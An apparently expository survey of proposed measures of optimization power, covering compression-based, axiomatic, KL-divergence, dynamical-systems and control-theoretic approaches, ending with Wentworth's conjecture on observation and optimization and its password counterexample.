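For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, which gives the following code:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability under m | Codeword length in bits |
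|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| Best | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With a uniform baseline, the average description is 2.31 bits long and the expected utility is 2.33. Making the middle outcome certain shortens the description by 0.67 bits and raises expected utility by 0.67. If the same preferences had utilities of 0, 30 and 40, the same action would shorten the description by 6.67 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these bits are just units of utility and can't measure optimization power.

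Wentworth noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for every positive number by which the utilities could be multiplied. But in the discussion he claimed that compression gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small, which utility alone doesn't. A reader had imagined a world with 2^100 possible states, of which a person dislikes a random quarter. Specifying one of the states the person likes still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying this person barely compresses the world. Wentworth answered that this is the right result, since the target is large and easy to hit.

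The reader's figure comes from counting acceptable states, as the tail measure does, and it is 0.42 bits however much the person dislikes the other quarter. Starting from a uniform baseline, Wentworth's formula gives a saving of 0.25 bits if the two kinds of state have utilities of 0 and 1, and 25 bits if they have utilities of 0 and 100.

Wentworth's result is more useful as a way to interpret goals. The cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of q and the KL divergence D(q‖m), so an agent that maximizes expected utility can be seen as making the world more predictable and more like the model m. If the entropy can't change, only the resemblance matters. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston already had the idea, and a commenter confirmed that Friston's theory of action contains the same cross-entropy term, often with a softmax of utilities as the preferred distribution.

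Others had also found that logic alone does not determine the conversion factor between utility and bits. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, assume that an agent is more likely to choose what it finds more desirable, and that gains in utility add up when events are combined. They show that the gain in utility from an event must then equal α log P, where P is the probability that the agent chooses it and α can be any positive constant. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) had derived a similar logarithmic rule for rewards.

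In some problems, the exchange rate has a natural value. Ortega and Braun use the example of a gas in a box. Compressing the gas narrows down where its particles are, and the work this takes per bit depends on the temperature. Another example is money that a gambler reinvests, where each doubling is a natural unit of success. Qian builds on this idea in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) and credits its core to John Kelly's 1956 gambling theory. A general measure of optimization would have to work for goals without such a unit.

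### Six requirements and what they leave

*Optimisation Measures* approaches the problem from the other end. It lists the properties that a measure should have and works out which formulas have them all. The measure takes the baseline p, the achieved distribution q and the utility function u, and returns a number OP(p, q, u). The first six requirements are exact:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
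2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: if one achieved distribution has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
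6. Convex-linearity: if a coin flip decides which of two actions to take, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, with the corresponding weights for a biased coin.

The seventh requirement, an informal one, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". The utility-weighted tail measure, for example, is weird because it is sensitive to an impossible outcome. A measure that only restates expected utility is not interesting.

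The post proves that the first six requirements lead to just such a restatement. By convex-linearity, the score of q is an average of scores for single outcomes, OP(p, q, u) = Σ q(x) v(x), where v(x) is the score for achieving x with certainty. By strict monotonicity, v must rank all gambles in the same order as u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions can do this only if they differ in nothing but zero and unit, so v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive a. The fourth requirement sets the score to zero when q equals p, which determines b. The result is

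OP(p, q, u) = (expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / c

where c = 1/a may depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on what the optimizer achieves. The two invariance requirements mean that c must grow in proportion when the utilities are multiplied and stay the same when they are shifted. One choice that always works is the difference between the highest and lowest utility. The post instead suggests the difference between the utilities of any two fixed outcomes, u(x₁) − u(x₂), but this works only if x₁ is the better of the two. Otherwise c is negative and improvements get negative scores.

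The theorem must also exclude constant utility functions, which describe an optimizer indifferent to what happens. If all utilities are equal, every score must be zero. But any other utility function can be shrunk toward zero, and so made arbitrarily close to constant, without changing its scores. The scores would then have to jump to zero in the limit, which would violate continuity.

The post acknowledges one possible way around the result, which is that someone might find a unit c that depends on the baseline and the utilities in an illuminating way. The baseline standard deviation is one such attempt, but it fails when the baseline is certain to produce one outcome. The choice of unit can affect only comparisons between tasks. Within a task, the score ranks actions as expected utility does and preserves the ratios between gains. The post calls the theorem moderately strong evidence that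 no measure can satisfy all seven requirements.

The tail measure escapes because it violates three of them. Take a uniform baseline over outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, and compare an action that guarantees the middle outcome with one that gives an even chance of the worst and the best:

| | Expected utility | Average tail score |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
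| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The tail scores are in the reverse order of the expected utilities, which violates strict monotonicity. The baseline's positive score violates the fourth requirement. Continuity fails when outcomes tie. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58 bits.

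Whether these violations matter depends on what the measure is for. A reader of the post questioned strict monotonicity with the example of someone who wants a high income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery seems harder. The reply was that a measure might reasonably credit only useful optimization, and that a difficult feat that gains little isn't very impressive in that sense. The disagreement is partly about whether optimization power should reflect difficulty, as the tail measure is meant to, or success.

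### The least disturbance that would do as well

The post's preferred way out is to give up convex-linearity. It develops a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, which starts from a measure of disturbance that ignores goals. An action can change the world a great deal without improving it. Garrabrant therefore counts only the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have done at least as well. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score for an improvement is

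OP⁺(p, q, u) = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of q

For example, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. An optimizer could reach the same expected utility while changing the baseline much less, by giving the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Of all distributions with an expected utility of 3, this is the closest to the uniform baseline, with a divergence of (1/3) log2(4/3) = 0.14 bits. The action's divergence is infinite because it rules out two outcomes that the baseline allows. Under Garrabrant's measure, everything beyond the 0.14 bits is wasted motion.

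The calculation is simpler with two outcomes, success and failure, since only one distribution has any given chance of success. Suppose the baseline succeeds half the time and an optimizer raises this to 80 percent. The score is

D(p‖q) = 0.5 log2(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log2(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits

The following table gives the scores for other success rates, together with the scores if the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence is swapped:

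| Chance of success | Garrabrant's measure, D(p‖q) | Order swapped, D(q‖p) | Average tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 |

In Garrabrant's version, a system that is certain to succeed gets an infinite score if the baseline can fail. A coin that always lands heads would count as infinitely optimized, which makes the measure hard to use for reliable systems. If the order of the two distributions is swapped, certainty of the best outcome scores −log2 of its baseline probability, the same as under the tail measure.

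The table also shows the effect of dropping convex-linearity. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to use the optimizer that succeeds 80 percent of the time or to leave the baseline alone. The overall chance of success is 65 percent, which scores 0.07 bits, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.16 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore can't be an average of scores for single outcomes. The post compares this to having entropy without the information content of individual messages. To score the optimizer, an observer has to know or estimate how often it succeeds, because a single success has no score of its own.

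The measure doesn't add up over successive steps either. Going from 50 to 65 percent scores 0.07 bits, and going from 65 to 80 percent, with 65 percent as the new baseline, scores 0.09. The total is 0.16 bits, half the score for going from 50 to 80 percent in one step. Shannon's information does add up over successive choices. The post names requirements for sequences of optimization events as the most promising direction for further work.

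When an action lowers expected utility, the post gives it a negative score whose size is the least disturbance of q that would restore the baseline's expected utility. The post claims that the combined measure satisfies every exact requirement except convex-linearity, but strict monotonicity can also fail for losses. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, an even chance of the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 and scores −0.020 bits. An action that produces the middle outcome 68 percent of the time and the worst outcome otherwise has a higher expected utility, 2.04, but a lower score, −0.037 bits. Measuring the loss as the least disturbance of the baseline that would lower its expected utility to the action's avoids this problem, because the score then depends only on expected utility. One of the post's footnotes gives a similar alternative.

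The next table compares the measures, leaving aside constant utility functions and baselines that rule out some outcomes. For Altair's measure, it uses the post's two-distribution version, which divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility.

| Requirement | Tail measure | Utility-weighted tail | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | no | no | yes, unless the baseline's expected utility is zero | yes |
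| Invariance under scaling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance under translation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | no | no | yes, with the same exception | for improvements |
| Convex-linearity | yes | yes | yes | no |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) independently introduces the version with the order swapped as a measure of how goal-directed a system is. The measure is how much better one can predict the system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The paper's model of a goal-pursuing system is a softmax of utilities, like Wentworth's, so it has the same problem with units. If a mouse always moves toward a piece of cheese, doubling the utilities sharpens the predictions and makes the mouse seem more goal-directed. To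 solve this, the paper uses whichever scale of the utilities predicts best. Doubling the utilities then halves the best scale and leaves the score unchanged.

For a single decision with a uniform baseline, their score equals the smallest D(p′‖p) among distributions with the same expected utility as the observed behavior. A mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 nats (the 0.28 bits in the table), and one that always finds it scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Unlike Garrabrant's measure, theirs gives the same score to a mouse that always avoids the cheese as to one that always finds it, because both behaviors are equally predictable from the utilities.

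One can also reason about optimization power without giving it a unit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an optimizer by an index k. At k = 0 the optimizer leaves the baseline unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of its target never falls, and it approaches the maximum as k goes to infinity. One of their example optimizers multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by e^(k·u) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling k. Another selects a best outcome whenever k is above zero. The same value of k can therefore mean a slight improvement for one optimizer and the maximum for another. Cross and colleagues define their catastrophic outcomes only in the limit of infinite k, where the choice of unit no longer matters.

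## Optimization as robust convergence to a target region

Measures that compare outcomes with a baseline need someone to specify the baseline and the goal. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines optimization by how a system moves. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to end up in a small target region from anywhere in a larger basin, even when something disturbs it along the way.

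The definition applies to a physically closed system that contains both the optimizer and whatever it optimizes. One of Flint's examples is a house under construction in a sealed chamber that also contains the builders, their food, a power source, the materials and the blueprint. If an outsider removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. The basin contains every arrangement of materials and healthy builders, and the target region contains the arrangements in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. Scrambling all the atoms would push the system out of the basin, and no house would result.

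Yudkowsky asks how improbable a finished result was, whereas Flint's test requires interfering with the process, or at least knowing what would happen if someone did.

### Examples and non-examples

Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1, calculates the slope 4x(x² − 2), moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of the slope, and repeats. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

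The basin doesn't include every number, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. If the program starts at −1, it ends at −√2. If it starts at 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. From 20, it overshoots past zero and also ends at −√2, and from above about 22.4, it overshoots by more each time until it fails. Finding the edge of the basin takes some work even for a program of a few lines.

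His verdicts on other systems show what the definition includes:

| System | Optimizing system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier would stop it |
| The same ball with a robot programmed to get it to the bottom | yes | The robot can lift the ball over barriers |
| Growing tree | yes | It grows toward full size even after losing branches |
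| Moving billiard balls | no | Moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | no | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | no | The target region is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule outside the bottle doesn't return |
| The whole universe | no, or barely | Nearly all possible configurations are already in the target region, which is maximum entropy |

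Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, since it keeps water molecules in a small part of the space they could occupy. He also asked whether the liver of a person trying to earn money optimizes for income, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint rejects the question, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He holds that only the whole system can be an optimizing system. Filan's own answer is that a liver optimizes for its functions in the body, not for income.

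Flint suggests three quantities for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large, without changing where it ends up. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The division is clear for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target region. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase elsewhere, but no comparably small change makes a ball in a valley roll to a different part of it. A commenter proposed adding speed, so that an AI's performance on a task would depend on how quickly it reaches the target region and how much disturbance it can withstand.

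Flint gives no formula for any of these quantities, and his example shows why robustness is hard to express as one number. Adding the robot to the valley helps the ball get past barriers but also creates new ways to fail, since flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Whether the system with the robot is more robust overall depends on how likely barriers and memory errors are.

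### Where the basin and the target region end

Flint notes that his concept is very close to an attractor in the theory of dynamical systems, which studies how states change over time. A later review of the essay argues that the two concepts are the same and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance either leaves the system in the basin, where it still converges, or pushes it out. Whether a system counts as optimizing then depends on how one draws the basin and the target region, and the definition has no rule for that.

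Another commenter showed how much this matters by redrawing Flint's non-examples. Suppose the capped bottle stands in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out. The water converges on the inside of the bottle if the basin includes molecules anywhere in the room, but the bottle fails the test if the basin includes only molecules already inside, as Flint assumes. A satellite in low orbit also passes if the target region is "scorched junk on the Earth's surface", because thin air slows it until it falls. An engine that keeps the satellite up is then a disturbance, although it would be part of the optimizing system if the target region were the original orbit.

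Other readers found that ordinary physical processes, such as the temperature evening out in a metal bar, also count as optimization. *Defining optimization*, another of Dovetail's reference pages, accepts this and treats simple attractors as boring optimizers.

Conversely, some goals seem to involve optimization but don't fit the definition. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target region, because there is always a faster speed to aim for. An AI that guards the position of a chess set but stops caring about the set once anyone moves it has a target region as large as its basin. Several readers therefore preferred a utility function, which can rank states without dividing them into good and bad.

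The definition is also hard to apply to computations that don't improve an answer gradually. A program can find the minimum of a suitable function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. Such a program has no running estimate to disturb. A defender of the definition replied that the basin contains every possible value of the memory cell that holds the answer, and the target region contains only the correct value. The critic objected that this would make almost every deterministic program an optimizer, including one that always prints the same number. The defender accepted that conclusion, but a definition that treats the two programs alike doesn't capture what makes the minimum-finding program useful.

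Requiring a closed system causes a more basic difficulty. A reader objected that entropy never decreases in a closed system, so the target region can't be smaller than the basin. For example, a mushroom that grows in a sealed box produces heat, and the atoms have more possible arrangements afterward than before. Liouville's theorem in classical mechanics makes the objection exact. If a state includes the position and momentum of every particle, a set of possible states keeps the same volume as a closed system evolves. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the differences between its possible starting points remain in the motion of molecules in the ground and the air. The set of possible states shrinks only in a partial description, such as the ball's position alone.

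Flint anticipates part of this. Because every closed system eventually runs down, he suggests judging a system only up to a certain time or assuming an outside source of power. Liouville's theorem holds over any period, so a time limit doesn't avoid it. Exchanging energy with the outside avoids the theorem, but then the system is no longer closed.

### Measuring the contraction in bits

An obvious way to turn Flint's definition into a number is to compare the sizes of the two regions:

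bits of convergence = log2 (volume of basin / volume of target region)

A marble can start anywhere in a bowl one metre across and comes to rest at the center. If the target region is one millimetre across, the bowl has 1,000,000 times its area, so the score is log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. If the target region is one micrometre across, the ratio of areas is 10^12 and the score is about 39.9 bits. The score is higher only because the target region is defined more narrowly, since the bowl is the same in both cases.

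The score depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the resolution. The marble's velocity also settles to zero, so an observer who resolves position to a millimetre and includes two velocity coordinates, each resolved to one part in a thousand, gets 39.9 bits. A commenter on Flint's essay noted that adding dummy coordinates that reset to zero at every step can make the score arbitrarily large. Similarly, a program that sets a 64-bit variable to zero scores 64 bits, and it would score 128 if the variable were twice as long.

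This number equals the tail measure with a uniform baseline over the basin and a ranking that treats all states in the target region as equally good. Flint's approach therefore still requires a choice of baseline, made by choosing the basin and coordinates. The number also has no term for speed or robustness, so a marble that takes an hour to sink through honey gets the same score as one that settles in seconds.

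The pseudonymous writer DragonGod proposes nearly the same number in *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* and calls it "work". Work is the entropy of the set of states at least as good as the starting state, minus the entropy of the set at least as good as the final state. In *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, DragonGod points out that "smaller" must be defined carefully when there are infinitely many states. A short interval around a square root contains as many points as the set of all positive numbers. Measuring the sets by length distinguishes them, but the positive numbers have infinite length, so the score is infinite.

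### Rankings of states in a moving system

Altair's 2023 drafts combine a dynamical system like Flint's with a ranking like Yudkowsky's. The system is deterministic and consists of a set of states and a rule for how each state changes over time. Altair counts any movement up the ranking as optimization, so a goal such as traveling ever faster qualifies even though it has no target region.

Suppose we rank the marble's positions so that lower is better. A marble that rolls from the rim to within half a millimetre of the center gains 19.9 bits, while one that starts 50 millimetres from the center gains 13.3. The average over all starting points is about 18.5 bits. Altair's correction for systems that climb the ranking by default subtracts this average, so the marble from the rim scores 1.4 bits, the other scores −5.2, and the average score is zero. The correction therefore removes the convergence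 that Flint wanted to capture, unless the comparison includes states in which the bowl has a different shape.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* describes a test of robustness in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many neighbors are on. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and a "glider gun" is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders. Altair would rank states by their number of gliders, change one cell at a time, run the game for 1,000 generations after each change, and count the gliders. He expects most changes either to do no damage or to stop nearly all glider production, but had not run the experiment.

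The same procedure could locate an optimizer. If changing certain cells destroys the optimization, the optimizer is arguably in those cells. Evolution has no such location, since life would regrow on any square mile where someone destroyed it. The procedure can also give wrong answers, because changing an empty cell might create a pattern that crashes into the gun. The cell would then look like part of the optimizer, although it only left room for the gun.

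Altair did not find a single number for robustness. He considered measuring how fast the score changes as each coordinate changes, but position and momentum have different units, which makes the rates hard to compare. He ended up favoring the average and spread of the scores that result from a probability distribution over starting states. This would at least settle the case of the ball and the robot, if someone could say how likely each disturbance is.

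Like Yudkowsky, Altair uses description length to decide which ranking a system follows. *Draft: Detecting optimization* measures description length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Altair adds that an optimizer is only part of the system, so any ranking stored inside the optimizer must have a much shorter description than the system's whole state. This gives a principled reason to prefer simple target regions, but no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

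Altair hoped this framework would make it possible to prove theorems about optimizing systems. He suspected, for example, that a theorem could identify the systems whose optimization grows exponentially, but the drafts contain no proof of one.

### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have proved a limit on convergence called the data-rate theorem. It gives the amount of data a sensor must send to a controller to stabilize an unstable system. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter presented a version in *Control Under Communication Constraints* (2004), and Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved one for systems with random disturbances the same year.

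The theorem concerns linear systems, in which the next state depends on the current state x and the control action u:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The eigenvalues of the matrix A describe how the system stretches or shrinks the state when nobody controls it. An eigenvalue of size 3 means that deviations in some direction triple at each step, and an eigenvalue of size 0.5 means that they halve. If the sensor can send R bits per step, stabilizing the system requires

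R > Σ log2 |λᵢ|, summed over the eigenvalues with |λᵢ| > 1

Any rate above this bound is also enough, provided the sensor can detect, and the controller can influence, every unstable direction. Directions that shrink by themselves add nothing to the bound, so a system with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 1.58 + 1 = 2.58 bits per step.

In the simplest unstable example, the state is a single number that triples at each step, so x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t). The theorem gives a limit of log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per step.

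The converse half follows from counting. Suppose the initial state can be anywhere in an interval of length L, and the controller must bring it into an interval of length M after t steps. With R bits per step, the sensor can send at most 2^(Rt) different sequences of messages, each of which leads to one sequence of actions. Any fixed sequence of actions only shifts the states, while the dynamics spread them apart by a factor of 3^t. It can therefore bring at most a length of M/3^t of the starting interval into the final one. To cover all starting states, 2^(Rt) × M/3^t must be at least L, which means that

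R ≥ log2 3 + (1/t) log2(L/M)

The last term vanishes as t grows, so no method can keep the state bounded forever with fewer than 1.58 bits per step, even with unlimited memory and computing power.

For achievability, the sensor divides the interval of possible states into equal parts and reports which one contains the state. The controller then shifts the middle of that part to zero. With four parts, the uncertainty falls to a quarter and then triples, so each step multiplies it by 3/4. The following table shows the result for an initial uncertainty of one metre:

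| Possible messages per step | Bits per step | Change in uncertainty per step | Uncertainty after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | × 1.5 | 58 m |
| 3 | 1.58 | × 1 | 1 m |
| 4 | 2 | × 0.75 | 0.06 m |

A controller can also get closer to the limit by using longer blocks, as in Shannon's compression theorem. Over five steps, an interval grows by a factor of 3^5 = 243. An 8-bit message every five steps can distinguish 256 parts of the interval, so the uncertainty shrinks slightly in each block. This takes only 1.6 bits per step.

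For systems that change continuously, the minimum information rate is the sum of the positive growth rates, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. An upright stick with its weight concentrated at the top, one metre above the hand, has a growth rate of √(9.8/1) = 3.1 per second, so balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits per second. A stick a quarter as long needs at least 9 bits per second, which fits with short sticks being harder to balance.

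The data-rate theorem meets the standard of a coding limit. Engineers want to stabilize machines whether or not anyone has defined a measure of optimization power, the limit depends on the system through one number, and the theorem proves both that stabilization is impossible below the limit and that it is possible above it. But that number describes the uncontrolled system and is the same for every controller, so it measures the difficulty of the task rather than the power of the controller.

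The counting argument also explains how the volume ratio relates to information. In several dimensions, one uncontrolled step multiplies volumes by |det A|, the size of the product of all the eigenvalues. After T steps,

log2 (volume of basin / volume of target region) ≤ T × (R − log2 |det A|)

If the state triples at each step, a contraction of 20 bits in ten steps therefore requires at least 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 bits of data per step. The marble can contract by the same amount with no data, sensor or controller. If friction and gravity halve its distance from the center in both directions at each step, then log2 |det A| = −2, which gives 20 bits in ten steps. The volume ratio doesn't distinguish a controller's contribution from what would have happened without it.

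### Invariance entropy

The data-rate theorem covers linear systems, but most real systems are nonlinear. Nair, Evans and two colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear systems in 2004 with a quantity they called topological feedback entropy. In 2009, Fritz Colonius and Christoph Kawan introduced invariance entropy, a closely related quantity with a simpler definition.

Let Q be a region in which a controller wants to keep the state, and let N(t) be the smallest number of control sequences such that, for every starting state in Q, at least one of them keeps the state in Q for t steps. The controller chooses a sequence once, at the start, and doesn't revise it. The invariance entropy is the growth rate of this number:

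h(Q) = lim (1/t) log2 N(t), as t goes to infinity

For the tripling state and the region from −1 to 1, three actions are enough at each step. The controller adds 2 if the state is in the lowest third of the region, 0 if it is in the middle third and −2 if it is in the highest third. Tripling stretches each third to the width of the whole region, and the action shifts it back into place. Over t steps this makes 3^t sequences, and the counting argument shows that fewer can't work. The invariance entropy is therefore log2 3, or about 1.58 bits per step.

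Invariance entropy also equals the lowest data rate at which a sensor and a controller can keep the state in Q. To achieve this rate, the sensor picks a control sequence at the start of each block that will keep the current state in Q, and sends the sequence's number to the controller. No lower rate is enough, because a controller that receives R bits per step can produce at most 2^(Rt) different sequences in t steps.

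Comparing this quantity with the volume ratio gives nearly opposite results:

| Task | Volume ratio | Lowest data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marble settles to within a millimetre | 19.9 bits | 0 |
| Marble settles to within a micrometre | 39.9 bits | 0 |
| Tripling state stays between −1 and 1 | 0 bits | 1.58 bits per step |

In the last task, the target region is the whole basin, as in Flint's bottle cap example. The task therefore involves no optimization under his definition, even though it is the only one of the three that requires a controller.

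### The information needed for precise control

The data-rate theorem gives a threshold for stability but doesn't specify how much information a controller needs to hold a noisy system close to a target. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the rate at which the controller needs that information. In the paper's model, a system moves randomly by itself, and a controller adds its own changes to keep the state in a steady distribution. The controller must receive information about the state at least as fast as the passive entropy rate, which is how fast the state's entropy would start to grow if the controller were switched off.

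The proof uses the fact that, in a steady state, the controller must remove entropy as fast as the random motion adds it. Each action shifts the state. For someone who knows the action, this changes the state's probable position but not the uncertainty about it. Any reduction in entropy must therefore come from the information the action carries about the state. Remembering earlier actions doesn't remove this requirement, because the random motion makes old information obsolete. In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had proved a related bound for a single step of control.

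A particle with random motion shows how the bound extends the data-rate theorem. Suppose that its deviation from the target grows at rate a, that it diffuses with coefficient D, and that the controller keeps it in a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ. Without control, the variance would grow at the rate 2aσ² + 2D. The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the bound in nats per unit of time is

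information rate ≥ a + D/σ²

If the controller tolerates large deviations, the second term vanishes and leaves a, the threshold from the data-rate theorem. The second term is the extra data rate needed for precision, and it quadruples when σ is halved.

If the particle returns to the target by itself, a is negative and the data-rate theorem requires no information. The new bound also requires none if the distribution is at least as wide as it would be without control, but is positive for any narrower distribution. Leighton and colleagues find the same pattern for a particle in a landscape shaped like a Mexican hat, where their bound limits control even at a stable point in the brim.

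Another of their examples is a bit that randomly flips between 0 and 1. The controller wants it to be 0 as often as possible. If ρ is the share of time the bit spends at 0 and γ is the flip rate, the bound is (2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) nats per unit of time. Converted to bits per average interval between passive flips, it gives:

| Share of time at 0 | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
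| 70% | 0.49 bits |
| 90% | 2.54 bits |
| 99% | 6.50 bits |

A controller can reach this bound, but only by sometimes flipping a correct bit. To keep the bit at 0 for 90 percent of the time, it should flip correct bits at about a ninth of the passive rate. If a controller flips only incorrect bits, each flip reveals with certainty that the bit was at 1, which takes more information than the goal requires. The best strategy is to make the controller's flips statistically identical to the passive flips run backward in time.

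Leighton and colleagues prove that this strategy reaches the bound whenever the random motion doesn't depend on the state. For those systems, as with a coding limit, there is both a bound and a strategy that achieves it. In other systems, the strategy approaches the bound when the controller holds the state very tightly, and they conjecture that it is close to optimal more generally. But the bound applies only to steady states, not to moving a system from one state to another in a limited time, so it doesn't cover much of what people mean by optimization, such as building a house.

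The passive entropy rate depends only on the system and the distribution that the controller maintains, so it again measures difficulty. It can still help to judge how much of the possible performance a controller gets from its information. Leighton and colleagues do this for bacteria that swim toward higher concentrations of a chemical. *E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a new direction. This is much slower than the best strategy with the same information. But that strategy requires sensing the full direction of travel, and a bacterium typically senses only whether the concentration is rising or falling. With this limitation and very little information, the best strategy is to reverse direction at a rate that depends on the heading, as *Vibrio cholerae* and some other bacteria do. Estimates of the information rate for bacteria that follow chemical gradients are around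 0.01 bits per second, so reversing may be close to the best strategy available to them.

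## How much steering one bit of observation can buy

The data-rate theorem gives the least a controller must observe to do one particular job. Wentworth (2023), in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, asked more generally how much any system can gain from what it observes. He conjectured that n more bits of observation allow at most n more bits of optimization. If true, this would have been the most direct analogue of Shannon's limits, because it would have held in every environment. The conjecture is false as stated, but true under some other definitions of "bits of optimization".

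### The conjecture

Wentworth defines optimization by analogy with channel capacity. A system receives a random goal G, written as a long string of fair coin flips. It also observes a variable O that is independent of G, then chooses an action A that can depend on both. The outcome Y depends on A, O and possibly further noise. The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information between G and Y, maximized over all ways of choosing actions. If the outcome reveals a lot about the goal, the system must have steered it. This definition needs no baseline distribution or preference ordering, because it measures how many different outcomes a system can bring about on demand.

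A policy is blind if its actions don't depend on O, and sighted if they do. The conjecture is

most bits with a sighted policy − most bits with a blind policy ≤ H(O)

In Wentworth's first example, all the variables are single bits and Y = A xor O, which means that Y is 1 if A and O differ and 0 if they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end can work this way. Suppose someone sets the lower switch without seeing the light, and the upper switch is equally likely to be up or down. If they can't see the upper switch, the light comes on half the time whatever they do, so they have zero bits of optimization. If they can see it, they can choose whether the light is on, which is 1 bit. The upper switch's position has an entropy of 1 bit, so the conjecture holds here with equality.

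### The password

Wentworth disproved the conjecture himself, building on attempted counterexamples by a reader, Yair Halberstadt. His counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. The action consists of a message and a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise the outcome is 0.

A system that sees the password can get a million bits through. A blind system guesses correctly with probability 2^−50, so its average is about 2^−50 × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Fifty bits of observation therefore add almost a million bits of optimization. The same calculation for shorter passwords gives:

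| Password length | Bits with a blind policy | Bits with a sighted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 bits | 977 | 1,000,000 |
| 50 bits | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 |

Even a one-bit password is worth half a million bits, and a longer message would make it worth more.

Wentworth then asked whether there is a limit to how much observation can improve on what the system can do without observing. He guessed that each bit of observation can roughly double the bits of optimization, although with the staircase light one bit of observation raises them from 0 to 1. One reader saw no reason to expect any limit. The reply was that a blind system can always guess what it would have seen and act on the guess.

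This reply leads to a short proof. Suppose O has k possible values. The blind system picks one of them at random and does what the sighted system would do on seeing it. The guess is right with probability 1/k, and in that case the outcome says as much about the goal as the sighted system's would. Not knowing whether the guess was right costs an observer at most h(1/k) bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/k. Therefore

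sighted bits ≤ k × (blind bits + h(1/k))

With one bit of observation, an optimizer can achieve at most twice the bits of optimization it could achieve blind, plus 2. With n bits of observation, the limit is 2^n times the blind bits, plus a term smaller than n + 1.45. Wentworth's guess is therefore correct apart from a small added term.

### Locks in a reversible world

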